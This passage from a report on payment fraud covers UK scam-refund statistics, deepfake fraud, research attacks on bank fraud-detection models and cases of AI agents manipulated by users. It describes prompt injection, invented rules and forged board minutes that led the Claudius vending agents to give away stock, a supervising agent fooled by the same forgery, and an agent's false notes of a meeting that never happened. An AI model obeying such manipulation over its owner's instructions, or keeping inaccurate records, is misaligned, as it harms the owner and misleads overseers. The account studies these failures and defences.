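Before the rule, the companies with the worst record received 25 to 40 times as much scam money, relative to their total payments, as those with the best. Afterwards, the five worst cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five best cut theirs by at most 23% and some did not improve at all. Frontier Economics take this as evidence that the rule worked, because the rule cost the worst companies most. Part of the pattern could be chance, since companies often do better after an unusually bad year, but chance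 alone is unlikely to explain such large falls at so many companies.

After seasonal adjustment, the value of scams was about 21% lower in the year after the rule began than in the last nine months of 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Scams fell from 1.8 to 1.2 basis points of the money sent through Faster Payments, Britain's main system for instant transfers. Checking the receiving account early matters because banks later recovered only 16% of the value of claims that qualified for a refund.

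Refunds to victims also rose, from 54% to 65% of losses. The Payment Systems Regulator, or PSR (2026), gives a higher figure of 88% for the first 18 months because it excludes claims that fall outside the rule. Customers made about 438,300 claims in that time, and 301,500 of them qualified.

The new controls and paperwork cost the industry an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year, so the benefit exceeded the cost by £17 million to £29 million. But scams that send money abroad, which the rule does not cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rule caused all of that growth, the net effect would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million, even after adding £18 million for scams reported late that the rule may also have prevented. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the rule also does not cover, rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million,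 but they were already growing before the rule began. Which? also reports a sharp rise in scams between two accounts at the same bank, which are outside the rule too.

### Did losses fall or rise?

UK Finance reported that authorised losses rose by 19% in 2025, but Frontier Economics found a lower level of scams that year than in 2023. The figures differ mainly because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it on the day of the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims closed in 2025 probably concern payments from before the rule.

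This does not explain everything that followed. The figures for the first half of 2026 imply that losses from scams other than investment scams rose by about 18% in a year, and most of those scams come to light much sooner than investment scams do. Frontier Economics' data end in September 2025, and they already showed the number of scam payments rising again that spring and summer, mostly for small sums. For a fair comparison, Frontier counted only scams that victims reported within six months, which leaves out many of the largest. The evidence that the rule reduced scams at first is fairly good, but criminals may since have reversed part of that reduction.

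### Synthetic voices and faces

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in London, asking for a secret transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, synthetic video and audio that imitate real people. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million, or about £20 million.

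The employee had treated a familiar face and voice as proof of identity, but criminals could copy both from public recordings, much as they could copy the data on a magnetic stripe. Calling the finance chief back on a number the company already had would have checked the request through a channel the criminals did not control.

Arup's loss is documented but unusual. British companies and individuals lost £5.6 million in 2025 to criminals posing as a senior manager, less than a third of what Arup lost in one fraud. These losses came from 197 cases and were 53% less than the year before. UK Finance does not categorise scams by whether the criminal used AI, so deepfakes may be contributing to other scams without appearing in the figures.

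Official warnings have focused more on methods than on amounts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior American officials. Frontier Economics thinks that without the refund rule, AI would probably have increased scams in Britain, but it could not estimate by how much.

Companies that sell defences give much larger figures. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which both sell fraud detection software, estimate that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion in 2025 to all fraud, with or without AI. BioCatch also counted 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions, in a year when confirmed authorised cases rose by only 7%. The two figures measure different things, because an attempt is whatever the company's software classifies as one. The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that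 generative AI could raise American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027. Nobody has yet counted losses from deepfakes on anything like that scale.

### Who should pay

Banks argue that they pay for a crime that mostly starts elsewhere. In UK Finance's data for 2025, 66% of authorised cases started online and 17% started on phone networks. By value the shares are much closer, at 32% and 28%, because scams that begin with a phone call tend to involve more money. The 66% includes every online source, although Computer Weekly attributed all of it to social media.

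Among scam cases with a known origin, the share that began online hardly changed, from 74% in 2025 to about 73% in the first half of 2026. The online share of all cases fell to 58%, but Minfin's *У Британії втрати від платіжного шахрайства сягнули майже £660 млн* (2026) reports that the origin of 21% of cases was unknown, up from 11% in 2025. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the platforms improved. The data also rely on what victims tell their banks, and UK Finance warns that victims do not always know where a scam began.

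That uncertainty helps the platforms, which can also say that they never see the payment. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has offered information instead of money. In October 2024 it announced an exchange of fraud data with two British banks, and the payments company Revolut replied that Meta should help pay for refunds. Sharing data seems to help. When UK Finance and a large platform tested this, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts.

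The banks' best argument is that platforms earn money from those adverts. According to a November 2025 Reuters report, Meta had projected internally that about 10% of its 2024 revenue would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and too broad. Reuters also reported that Meta barred advertisers only when its software estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. A high threshold protects honest advertisers, but a platform that does not pay for the frauds it misses has little financial reason to lower the threshold. Receiving banks were in the same position before October 2024.

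Some economists also worry that customers who expect a refund will take less care, a problem called moral hazard. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that the regulator sees no evidence of a significant problem. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, and 0.5% by value because the customer had invented the scam.

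These rejection rates are weak evidence because they depend on what a bank can prove. One company rejected more than a quarter of its claims because of customer carelessness while others rejected none, and banks told Frontier Economics that the standard was hard to apply. The first year was also an easy test of whether refunds make people careless, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025. If awareness grows, the £100 deduction may matter more, at least for purchase scams, where it is about 15% of the average loss.

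Making platforms pay would give them a reason to look for scams in the adverts they carry before anyone reaches a payment screen, though it would not remove moral hazard among customers. In November 2025 European Union negotiators agreed on a limited version, under which a platform would have to compensate banks for refunds if somebody had told it about fraudulent content and it had failed to remove it. In Britain, the PSR plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use.

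## 2018 to 2026: research attacks on bank fraud models

In the scams described in section 7, the bank's model often had little to detect, because the real customer made the payment. Researchers have also studied criminals who make the payment themselves and disguise it to get past the model. Many of the researchers' methods came from image recognition, where tiny changes can mislead a classifier. For example, an attacker can alter the colours in a photograph of a panda so slightly that people see no difference, but the classifier labels it a gibbon.

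### Why payments differ from pictures

A thief can freely choose only a few details of a bank transfer, mainly the amount and the time, whereas an attacker can change each pixel of a picture separately. Lunghi and colleagues point out that aggregated features, such as average spending, depend on the account's past use, which limits the thief further.

Suppose a customer has made three payments this month, totalling €600. An attack algorithm designed for images might find that the fraud model would approve the next payment if the month's figures were four payments, a total of €650 and an average of €500. No payment can produce those figures, because four payments totalling €650 average €162.50.

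In other ways the thief has more freedom. A disguised picture must look almost identical to the original, but nobody sees the undisguised version of a fraudulent payment, so the changes can be of any size. But each change has a drawback. A smaller payment brings in less, and an older account takes time or money to obtain. The thief also has to decide whether to make each payment when the opportunity arises, without knowing whether a better one will follow.

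In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues disguised fraudulent bank transfers using three methods like those used to fool image classifiers. The most successful method fooled the neural network it was designed for 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the same disguised frauds also fooled a random forest trained on the same data. Many of these disguised frauds might not have matched any payment a thief could really make.

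### Testing frauds on a copy of the model

In 2018, some of the same researchers had simulated criminals who copied their victims' spending habits. In the main experiment of the 2020 study, the simulated criminals also had a surrogate model of the bank's detector, and sent only payments that the surrogate did not flag as fraud. Carminati and colleagues assumed that the criminals controlled their victims' accounts and could see at least a month of past payments.

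The data covered about a million transfers from one banking group, made between 2012 and 2015. None was known to be fraudulent, so the researchers added artificial frauds designed with the help of banking experts. They trained six detectors on four months of payments and attacked them in the fifth. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of payments, roughly as many as the bank's staff could review.

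The researchers rated each detector on ordinary frauds with several measures, including the F1 score. If *P* is the share of alerts that are fraud (the precision) and *R* is the share of frauds caught (the recall), then

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A model's F1 score is high only if it catches a large share of frauds and a large share of its alerts are fraud. The first model in section 1 caught 90% of frauds, but only 8.3% of its alerts were fraud, so its F1 score is about 0.15.

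The table shows results for attackers who knew nothing about the detector and had only an older dataset from the same bank. The ranges cover three plans, from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five payments of €15,000.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary frauds | Disguised payments that passed | Attacks noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.82 | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (decision trees built in sequence) | 0.80 | 80–87% | 26–69% |
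| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 0.76 | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 0.74 | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 0.39 | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Banksealer (the bank's own system) | 0.10 | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The random forest caught 96% of ordinary frauds but only about 40% of the disguised ones. It was still among the hardest detectors to evade, and those that did worst on ordinary frauds were among the easiest. Lowd and Meek, by contrast, had found that the more accurate spam filter was easier to evade. Banksealer did poorly partly because the researchers kept the settings the bank's analysts had chosen.

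The plans required several payments from each victim, which makes a 60% chance of passing less attractive to a thief. If each payment independently had a 60% chance, four in a row would all pass only 13% of the time. Against the random forest, between 7% and 32% of attacks went completely unnoticed. Carminati and colleagues concluded that the method would be too risky for a real criminal to use against such a detector, and that the bank data needed to build the surrogate would be very hard to get.

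Knowing the detector's features or having its training data helped the attackers surprisingly little. An exact copy of the detector let them avoid every alert, but they had to abandon the many frauds it flagged. With a copy of the random forest, they gave up more than 60% of their planned payments and stole about a third as much as they could from a bank that used logistic regression.

### Six successes out of 44

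In *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021), Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues at Sony adapted three attacks on image-recognition models to data arranged in rows and columns. Their published experiment used 1,000 German loan applications and treated the 300 rejected ones as fraud.

At first, all three attacks failed every time because they counted any risk score below 0.5 as a success, while this model rejected applications that scored above 0.192. Fraud models often have low thresholds because fraud is rare, so most scores are low. Once the researchers corrected the threshold in the attacks, the attacks succeeded on all 82 risky applications that the model had caught. They still succeeded when the researchers ruled out impossible values and changes to details such as the applicant's age.

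They also discouraged changes to the fields that staff would be most likely to check. For one attack, this cut the number of such changes from 592 to 214. In one case, changing a single answer about the applicant's bank account turned a rejection into an acceptance.

A 100% success rate on this dataset is weak evidence about fraud, because the data records credit risk instead and the attacks could test every change on the model itself. In a more realistic test, the researchers used a surrogate model to disguise 44 fraudulent transactions and submitted them to a working system, which they did not name for security reasons. The system gave 35 of them lower risk scores than the originals and accepted six without human review.

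Six out of 44 is 13.6%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 27%. Even 6% would be enough for the thief in section 1, who breaks even at 5%. At 13.6%, a $10 card would bring in $27 on average. These figures leave out the cost of building the surrogate. Building one is worthwhile only if the thief can use it many times before the defender repairs the system.

### Frauds that become training data

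An undetected fraud can make the next one easier. It becomes part of the customer's history, so a slightly larger payment looks less unusual. If nobody reports it, it also enters the training data as an honest payment. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated criminals who used this to steal increasing amounts from the same victims.

The researchers used transfers from an Italian bank, along with mostly artificial frauds, and attacked six types of detector over two months. Each attack had 30 victims, and the detectors retrained every week or every two weeks. Attackers with little or no knowledge of the detector stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average, or roughly €1,400 to €12,900 per victim. The detectors eventually caught a fraud against 53% to 91% of the victims, but often too late to prevent large losses. An attacker with an exact copy of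 the weakest detector stole just over €1 million.

Paladini and colleagues assumed, however, that thefts from a victim would continue until the detector flagged a payment. The losses over two months are probably too high, because real customers may notice that thousands of euros are missing and call the bank, and the bank in section 1 blocked most affected cards within ten days. On the other hand, the detectors flagged 4% to 9% of honest payments, far more than most banks could review, which made it harder for the attackers to avoid detection.

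Lunghi and colleagues doubted that thieves could add enough payments to affect a bank's whole model, and the results also do not refute this. The successful frauds made up only about 1 to 2.5 of every 10,000 payments in the data, and retraining every week instead of every two weeks made no substantial difference overall. Much of the attackers' gain may therefore have come from changing their victims' own histories, which takes only a few payments.

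As a defence, Paladini and colleagues created artificial frauds before the attack began. They took real payments, kept the amount and time, and changed details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the recipient and the internet connection. If the detector missed one of these altered payments, they labelled it as fraud and added it to the training data.

Against attackers with limited knowledge, the defence sometimes stopped every fraud and in other cases cut losses by up to 96%. Against attackers who knew everything, including the defence, it usually cut losses by 18% to 84%. The active learning detector benefited least, and its losses sometimes rose.

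The defence also increased false positives by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. A model that had flagged 5% of honest payments would then flag between 5.7% and 9.1%. The bank would flag these extra payments even if no such attack ever came. The same researchers designed both the attack and the defence, so they had the advantage of knowing the attack's general form.

### Choosing features at random

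Training a model on disguised frauds is called adversarial training. Lunghi and colleagues warn that it typically protects only against the kinds of disguise used in training, and that it makes the model less accurate on ordinary payments. In 2026, Tan, Zhao and colleagues proposed a different defence, GAMER, in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*. Part of the system ignores some features at random, so a fraudster may spend effort falsifying a feature that the model doesn't use.

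Tan and colleagues treat the choice as a game for each feature. Let *C* be the cost of falsifying the feature, and let Δ*U* be the amount by which falsifying it raises the fraudster's average takings when the model uses it. If the model uses the feature with probability *p*, falsifying it is worthwhile only if *p* × Δ*U* is greater than *C*. The best probability for the defender is therefore

*p* = min(1, *C* / Δ*U*).

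The model can safely use a feature every time if falsifying it costs more than the fraudster could gain. It should use each of the other features with a probability that is lower when the feature is cheaper to falsify or the fraudster could gain more. These probabilities are the defender's side of a Nash equilibrium.

The payment company that worked with the researchers found that fraudsters paid around $21 for a new account and $42 for one about six months old, so falsifying an account's age by buying an old one costs an extra $21. Suppose the model can also use a description of the account holder's business, which costs $3 to falsify, and that a fraudster would make $60 an attempt if the model used neither feature. A genuine feature lowers this by $20 because it helps the model catch more fraud, and a falsified one raises it by $10 because it misleads the model. Δ*U* is therefore $30 for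 each feature.

The model should use the account's age 70% of the time and the description 10% of the time. The table compares this with other choices, assuming the fraudster always makes the best reply.

| Model uses account age | Model uses description | Fraudster's best reply | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Never | Falsify neither | $60 |
| Always | Always | Falsify both | $56 |
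| Half the time | Half the time | Falsify only the description | $52 |
| Always | Never | Falsify the age | $49 |
| 70% of the time | 10% of the time | Nothing beats falsifying neither | $44 |

At 70%, falsifying the age raises the fraudster's takings by 70% of $30, which is exactly the $21 it costs. The fraudster may still falsify it, and in this example's equilibrium they falsify each feature two times in three. The defender would do better to use a feature every time if the fraudster never falsified it, and to ignore it if they always did.

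A fraudster might learn how often GAMER uses each feature by averaging the results of repeated tests, a method Lowd and Meek expected to defeat random answers from a spam filter. But the fraudster still wouldn't know which features GAMER will use for the next payment, so may not profit from knowing the percentages.

Tan and colleagues give an example with one feature, where a fraudster pays $4 to falsify it and gains $50 from each fraud that passes. A model that always used the feature would leave the fraudster an average profit of $14.80, and adversarial training would reduce this only to $14.41. They calculate that using the feature at random, 45% of the time, would reduce the profit to $11.34. Their payoffs actually give about 47% and $11.48, but this small error doesn't affect the argument.

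The game is much simpler than real fraud detection. It treats features separately, though real models find patterns in how features combine. It assumes that the defender can estimate the fraudster's costs and gains. It is also zero-sum, so the defender gains whatever the fraudster loses, including money spent on falsifying features. Brückner and Scheffer had avoided this last assumption.

### Why using fewer features might help

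Tan and colleagues also give a reason to use fewer features even if the fraudster doesn't weigh up costs. A model is most likely to make mistakes on payments unlike any it has seen, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of features. If there are *N* past payments and *d* features with the same range *L*, and each past payment is a reliable guide only to new ones within a region of width ε, then the share of possible payments that the data cover is at most

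*N* × (ε / *L*)^*d*.

Suppose there are a million past payments and each region spans a tenth of each feature's range. With six features, the payments could cover every region. With eight, they could cover at most 1% of the regions, and with ten, at most 0.01%.

This argument probably explains little of GAMER's success on real payments. The company's data had 302 features, and GAMER used each one between 65% and 90% of the time, so even at the lower rate it used about 200 at once. The coverage in the example is already tiny with ten features, and with 200 it is effectively zero. GAMER more likely succeeded because the model came to rely less on features that were easy to falsify.

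### A second model to spot falsification

Ignoring features wastes information when a payment is genuine, so GAMER also runs an ordinary model that uses every feature. If that model classifies a payment as fraud, GAMER accepts the result, since nobody would falsify a feature to get caught. If it classifies the payment as genuine, GAMER compares the two models' scores.

The two models' scores usually agree on genuine payments, and a large gap suggests that somebody has falsified a feature. The researchers suggest setting the limit on this gap so that only 5% of the training payments exceed it. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and a new payment comes from a bought account. The ordinary model relies on the account's age and gives the payment 0.1, while the model that ignores some features gives it 0.7. The gap of 0.6 exceeds the limit, so GAMER uses the second model's score and flags the payment. It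 can therefore catch frauds that the ordinary model misses, but it cannot remove any of that model's false positives.

Tan and colleagues first tested GAMER on public datasets with simulated fraudsters. On one set of online payments, the strongest attack by a fraudster who considered costs reduced an ordinary model's F1 score to 0.42, while GAMER scored 0.67. Without an attack, the ordinary model scored 0.83, GAMER scored 0.80, and models given four kinds of adversarial training scored only 0.52 to 0.61. The low scores for adversarial training support Lunghi and colleagues' warning that it can worsen performance when there is no attack. GAMER had the advantage of being given the simulated fraudster's costs, but errors of up to 300% in those costs lowered its average score by only 6.5%.

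### The attacks of January 2023

The most valuable test used payments between businesses on a large online payment company's platform. The platform handled about 110,000 such payments a day, and users reported 200 to 300 of them as fraud. The researchers trained their models on payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022 and tested them on those from 28 November to 28 January.

On 1 January 2023, attacks on the company suddenly became much worse, doubling its rate of losses that month. Its risk department concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detection system and falsified their transactions to exploit them. Most earlier tests in this field had relied on frauds invented by researchers. Tan and colleagues believed their test was the first to use transactions falsified by real fraudsters.

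Security experts at the company divided the features into three groups by how hard they would be to falsify. GAMER then used the hardest group 90% of the time, the middle group 85% and the easiest 65%. The table gives F1 scores over the whole test period for two types of model. TabNet is a neural network designed for tables. The researchers describe it as based on the transformer, the design behind most language models. LightGBM uses decision trees.

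| Method | TabNet | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| Best adversarial training | 0.583 | not tested |
| GAMER | 0.683 | 0.666 |

GAMER's scores are about 24% higher than those of ordinary training, and three of the four kinds of adversarial training did worse than no defence. The abstract gives an average gain of 67.5% over the two months, but that figure comes from comparing GAMER each day with its own ordinary model, not with rival defences. The 24% figure is a better guide to the improvement over the whole period, because the ordinary model did very badly on some days in January, and low starting scores can inflate the average of daily percentage gains. A rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is a gain of 150%, while a rise from 0.7 to 0.75 is only 7%.

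The test also favoured GAMER because the researchers trained the models once and did not update them during the two months, whereas a company under attack would normally retrain its model or add new rules. As in the tests of DC-1 and other earlier detectors, the fraudsters had faced only the company's existing system, not the model being tested.

Tan and colleagues report that using GAMER in practice raised the estimated cost to fraudsters by roughly 20% and reduced daily attempts by 10% to 20%. They do not say how long the comparison lasted or what else changed, so other measures may account for part of the fall in attempts.

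### Do criminals attack models this way?

These experiments provide little evidence that criminals use surrogate models or optimisation algorithms. In the two Milan studies the attackers were computer programs, and in the test on a live system they were Sony's own researchers. The fraudsters of January 2023 were real, but the company's account does not explain how they found the flaws. They may have used an algorithm or simply tried different transactions until some went through.

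Fraudsters' use of trial and error is well documented. Igor used it against PayPal, and card testers use it every day. With a surrogate model, they would use up fewer stolen cards, but they would first have to obtain the data to build it. Tan and colleagues themselves cite a 2023 paper whose title begins "Real attackers don't compute gradients", a reference to the calculations behind many image attacks.

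Outsiders also cannot easily check the most realistic results, because the bank and company data are private and Sony's researchers could not describe the system they attacked. Three of the nine GAMER authors work for Ant Group, the Chinese company behind Alipay, and the experts who estimated the costs of falsification worked for the payment company that supplied the data. That cooperation gave the researchers access to real attacks, but also gave some of the people involved an interest in a good result. The studies are more useful for comparing detectors under the same attack than for predicting how much a bank would lose.

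The evidence that fraudsters respond to costs depends less on how they find a disguise. According to the payment company's statistics, over 60% of fraudsters gave up buying new accounts for such attacks when the price rose. Tan and colleagues do not say how much the price rose or how many fraudsters the figure covers. Still, the figure fits the break-even rule in section 1 and suggests that many of these fraudsters had small profit margins.

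The account prices also show that age alone is a limited defence. Six months of extra age adds $21 to the price of an account, or about 12 cents a day. If the price kept rising at that rate, the shop in section 3 would have to require accounts more than two years old to deter a fraudster who stood to gain $100.

Tan and colleagues say that regulators' data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms once this one became more expensive to attack, so some of the fall in attempts was fraud moving elsewhere.

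## 2023 to 2026: AI agents cheated by the people they deal with

People can try to persuade a program built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, because it reads ordinary sentences and acts on them. A thief can disguise a payment from a bank's fraud model but cannot argue with the model. In December 2023 a visitor to a Californian car dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. The dealer lost nothing, because the chatbot had no power to sell cars. Within a year, people were giving programs built on language models control of real money.

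The makers of Freysa, an online game that opened in November 2024, gave an AI agent control of some cryptocurrency and instructed it never to release the money. Anyone could pay to send the agent a message, and most of each fee went into the prize. The fee started at about $10 and rose with every message, to around $450. The first 481 messages failed, and the sender of the 482nd won the whole prize, by then worth about $47,000. About 195 people played.

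The winning message convinced the model that its function for paying money out was the one for accepting money, and then offered a contribution. The winner didn't have to persuade the agent to break its rule. By the rule in section 1, a player paying a $450 fee needed a slightly less than 1% chance of winning to break even. The makers risked little because the losing players had paid for most of the prize, but an ordinary shop can't charge people $450 to ask for a discount.

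### An agent with a budget

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, had one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the set-up, which had the five parts any such agent needs.

| Part | Purpose | In the office shop |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and chooses what to write or do next | Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius |
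| Instructions | Tell the model what the owner wants | Make a profit, and don't let the balance fall below zero |
| Tools | Let the model act | Web search, email, chat with customers, control of prices |
| Memory | Keeps information for later | Notes on balances and expected cash flow |
| Funds | Pay for what the agent buys | A starting balance |

The agent needed notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once.

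An agent's model receives the owner's instructions, customers' messages, web pages and its own notes all as text. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency and can fail. A bank can check a chip card's code against a secret key, but a model usually has no such proof of who wrote a sentence or whether it is true.

People can therefore deceive an agent by argument, as the scammer in section 7 deceived the retired teacher. They invent a reason, claim authority or keep asking. The agent identifies them correctly as customers but still does what they ask. In prompt injection, the attacker puts text where the agent will read it, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Krebs on Security (2026), a website about computer crime, calls this "machines social engineering other machines", although a person often writes the text.

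### The office shop in 2025

The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. People from Andon Labs restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. It refused to order sensitive items or explain how to make harmful substances, but it was much worse at protecting the shop's money. Employees talked it into issuing discount codes, and others then used those discounts to lower their own quoted prices. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. The cubes began as one employee's joke, but others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the metal cost. The shop's sharpest loss came when Claudius bought a large batch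 of cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. Suppose an item costs the shop $8 and has a list price of $10. With the discount, the average sale brings in about $7.53, so the shop loses about $0.47 per sale instead of making $2. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

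Many of Claudius's losses came from its own mistakes rather than from tricks. It ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. Its notes were also unreliable. After claiming to be a person in a blue blazer, it recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never happened.

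Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests. That would explain why it refused dangerous requests but agreed to expensive ones, since a request for a discount looks harmless. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Project Vend*, a blog post about the experiment, that gullibility was the first problem he thought of when he read about the set-up.

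### Better tools and required procedures

In December 2025 Anthropic published a second report with the same main title, *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It managed two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on.

Claudius could now see what the shop had paid for each item, track customers and orders in software, and compare suppliers using a web browser. It could also send payment links and collect the money before ordering goods, so the shop would not be stuck with a tungsten cube if the customer no longer wanted it. Claudius still could not pay suppliers itself, so a person saw every purchase before the shop paid for it.

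Anthropic thought that making Claudius follow set procedures was one of the most useful changes. In the first phase, Claudius would answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying, and its prices became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise, and many of its products made a profit.

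Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same months, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed. Anthropic also acknowledges that the employees who were the customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so part of the fall in bad discounts may have come from fewer attempts.

The employees had meanwhile found other tricks, some of which worked. During a vote on a name for a new supervising agent, an employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for one option, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After more confusion, it announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the project had to intervene. Claudius was also willing to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Anthropic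 had deliberately added no special defences against manipulation, so the shop was a test of what newer models and ordinary business tools could do without them.

### The supervising agent

The supervising agent, Seymour Cash, set Claudius sales targets, and Claudius needed Seymour's approval for financial decisions. After Seymour arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Seymour tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Seymour rejected more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many.

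Anthropic concluded that the shop may have become profitable in spite of Seymour, the supervising agent. Both agents ran on the same underlying model and shared many weaknesses. Seymour would have looked successful from the discount figures alone, just as a bank's fraud controls look successful when fraud moves to a channel the bank does not count.

### Three weeks in a newsroom

Anthropic then invited outsiders to attack the system. In mid-November 2025 it installed a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, with a starting balance of $1,000. The newspaper's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes the next three weeks, in which the journalists dealt with two versions of Claudius.

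| | First week | Rest of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Purchases | A person approved each one | Claudius could place orders of up to $80 |
| Supervising agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| What persuaded the agents | A long conversation and an invented rule | Forged company papers |
| Prices afterwards | Zero | Zero |
| Reported loss | More than $1,000 | Not given |

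At first only a few people could write to Claudius, and it was strict. It said it would not order a PlayStation "under any conditions". Then nearly 70 journalists joined the channel. One of them, Katherine Long, spent hours and more than 140 messages trying to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Claudius eventually announced that everything would be free for two hours.

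Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, prolonged the arrangement by telling Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing somebody's identity in the chat and had to stop charging. The rule did not exist, but Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time, it approved buying a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away.

These purchases happened in the version where a person approved each order. That person was Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted the machine and wrote the article, and she was taking part in a test of how badly things could go. An approver with an interest in the shop's profits would presumably have refused the PlayStation. The newspaper later returned it, which may be why the loss is hundreds of dollars in the headline but more than $1,000 in the article.

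The second version resisted for a while. Seymour ended the free offer, and Claudius rejected requests for lower prices and special orders. Long then produced a document stating that the business existed partly to bring joy to the newspaper's staff. She added fake board minutes, according to which the directors had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit.

Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and that this looked like an attempt at fraud. Seymour replied that Long must get one of four named people to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should ignore the minutes until then. The article contains no record of such a confirmation, but after the two agents discussed the matter further, Seymour accepted the board's decision and everything became free again.

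The newer model was harder to persuade, since Long had to forge documents, whereas Barry had only needed to mention a rule. But according to the article, the minutes were obviously written by AI, so they probably took little work. The $80 limit would have blocked the PlayStation, but it could not protect the stock Claudius already had, and 12 orders of $80 would have used up almost the whole starting balance.

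Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals and limits more easily because its context window had filled with conversations. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the experiment, said the model also had fewer safeguards than the versions Anthropic offers to customers. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from the companies whose system failed, and neither explains why Claudius later obeyed a forgery it had correctly identified.

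### When two checks share their evidence

The value of a second check depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first:

*P*(both fooled) = *P*(agent fooled) × *P*(supervisor fooled, given that the agent was).

Suppose an agent falls for one trick in ten. If its supervisor also falls for one in ten and makes its mistakes independently, only one trick in 100 gets past both. But if the supervisor falls for eight out of ten of the tricks that fooled the agent, eight in 100 get past both, only slightly fewer than the ten that would succeed with no supervisor.

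Seymour was likely to fail in the same cases as Claudius, because it used the same model and what it knew about the board came from the forged minutes and Claudius's messages about them. Its attempt at verification was also weak. Seymour asked for confirmation from a "board member", but the minutes named people in the chat as directors, so it may have taken its list of trustworthy people from the forgery. The list included a Rob, probably the Rob Barry who had invented a company rule the week before.

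Checking with a contact already on file would have exposed the deception, as in the video-call fraud at Arup. Andon Labs, which ran the system, knew that the business had no such board. A much simpler program with a fixed list of people allowed to change prices would have guarded against this better than Seymour did, because no document posted by a customer could have altered the list.

### A simulated market with dishonest sellers

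Each office trial happens only once, but *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation to repeat the same attacks on several models. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, built a market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with their agents, receive offers and pay.

They created invented Mexican restaurants and contractors, with 33 customers and 99 businesses in a small market and 100 customers and 300 businesses in a larger one. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating. The benefit to the customer was

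*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price paid and *V*, the value of a suitable order, is twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, so that *V* is $22. A suitable restaurant that charges $9 gives a benefit of $13. One that charges the same but has no outdoor seating gives a loss of $9, because the customer has paid for something that does not meet the request.

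In the test of manipulation, dishonest businesses put one of five kinds of text in their descriptions:

- false awards and certificates;
- invented reviews and claims of popularity;
- warnings that competitors might poison their customers;
- prompt injection that posed as an instruction to choose the business;
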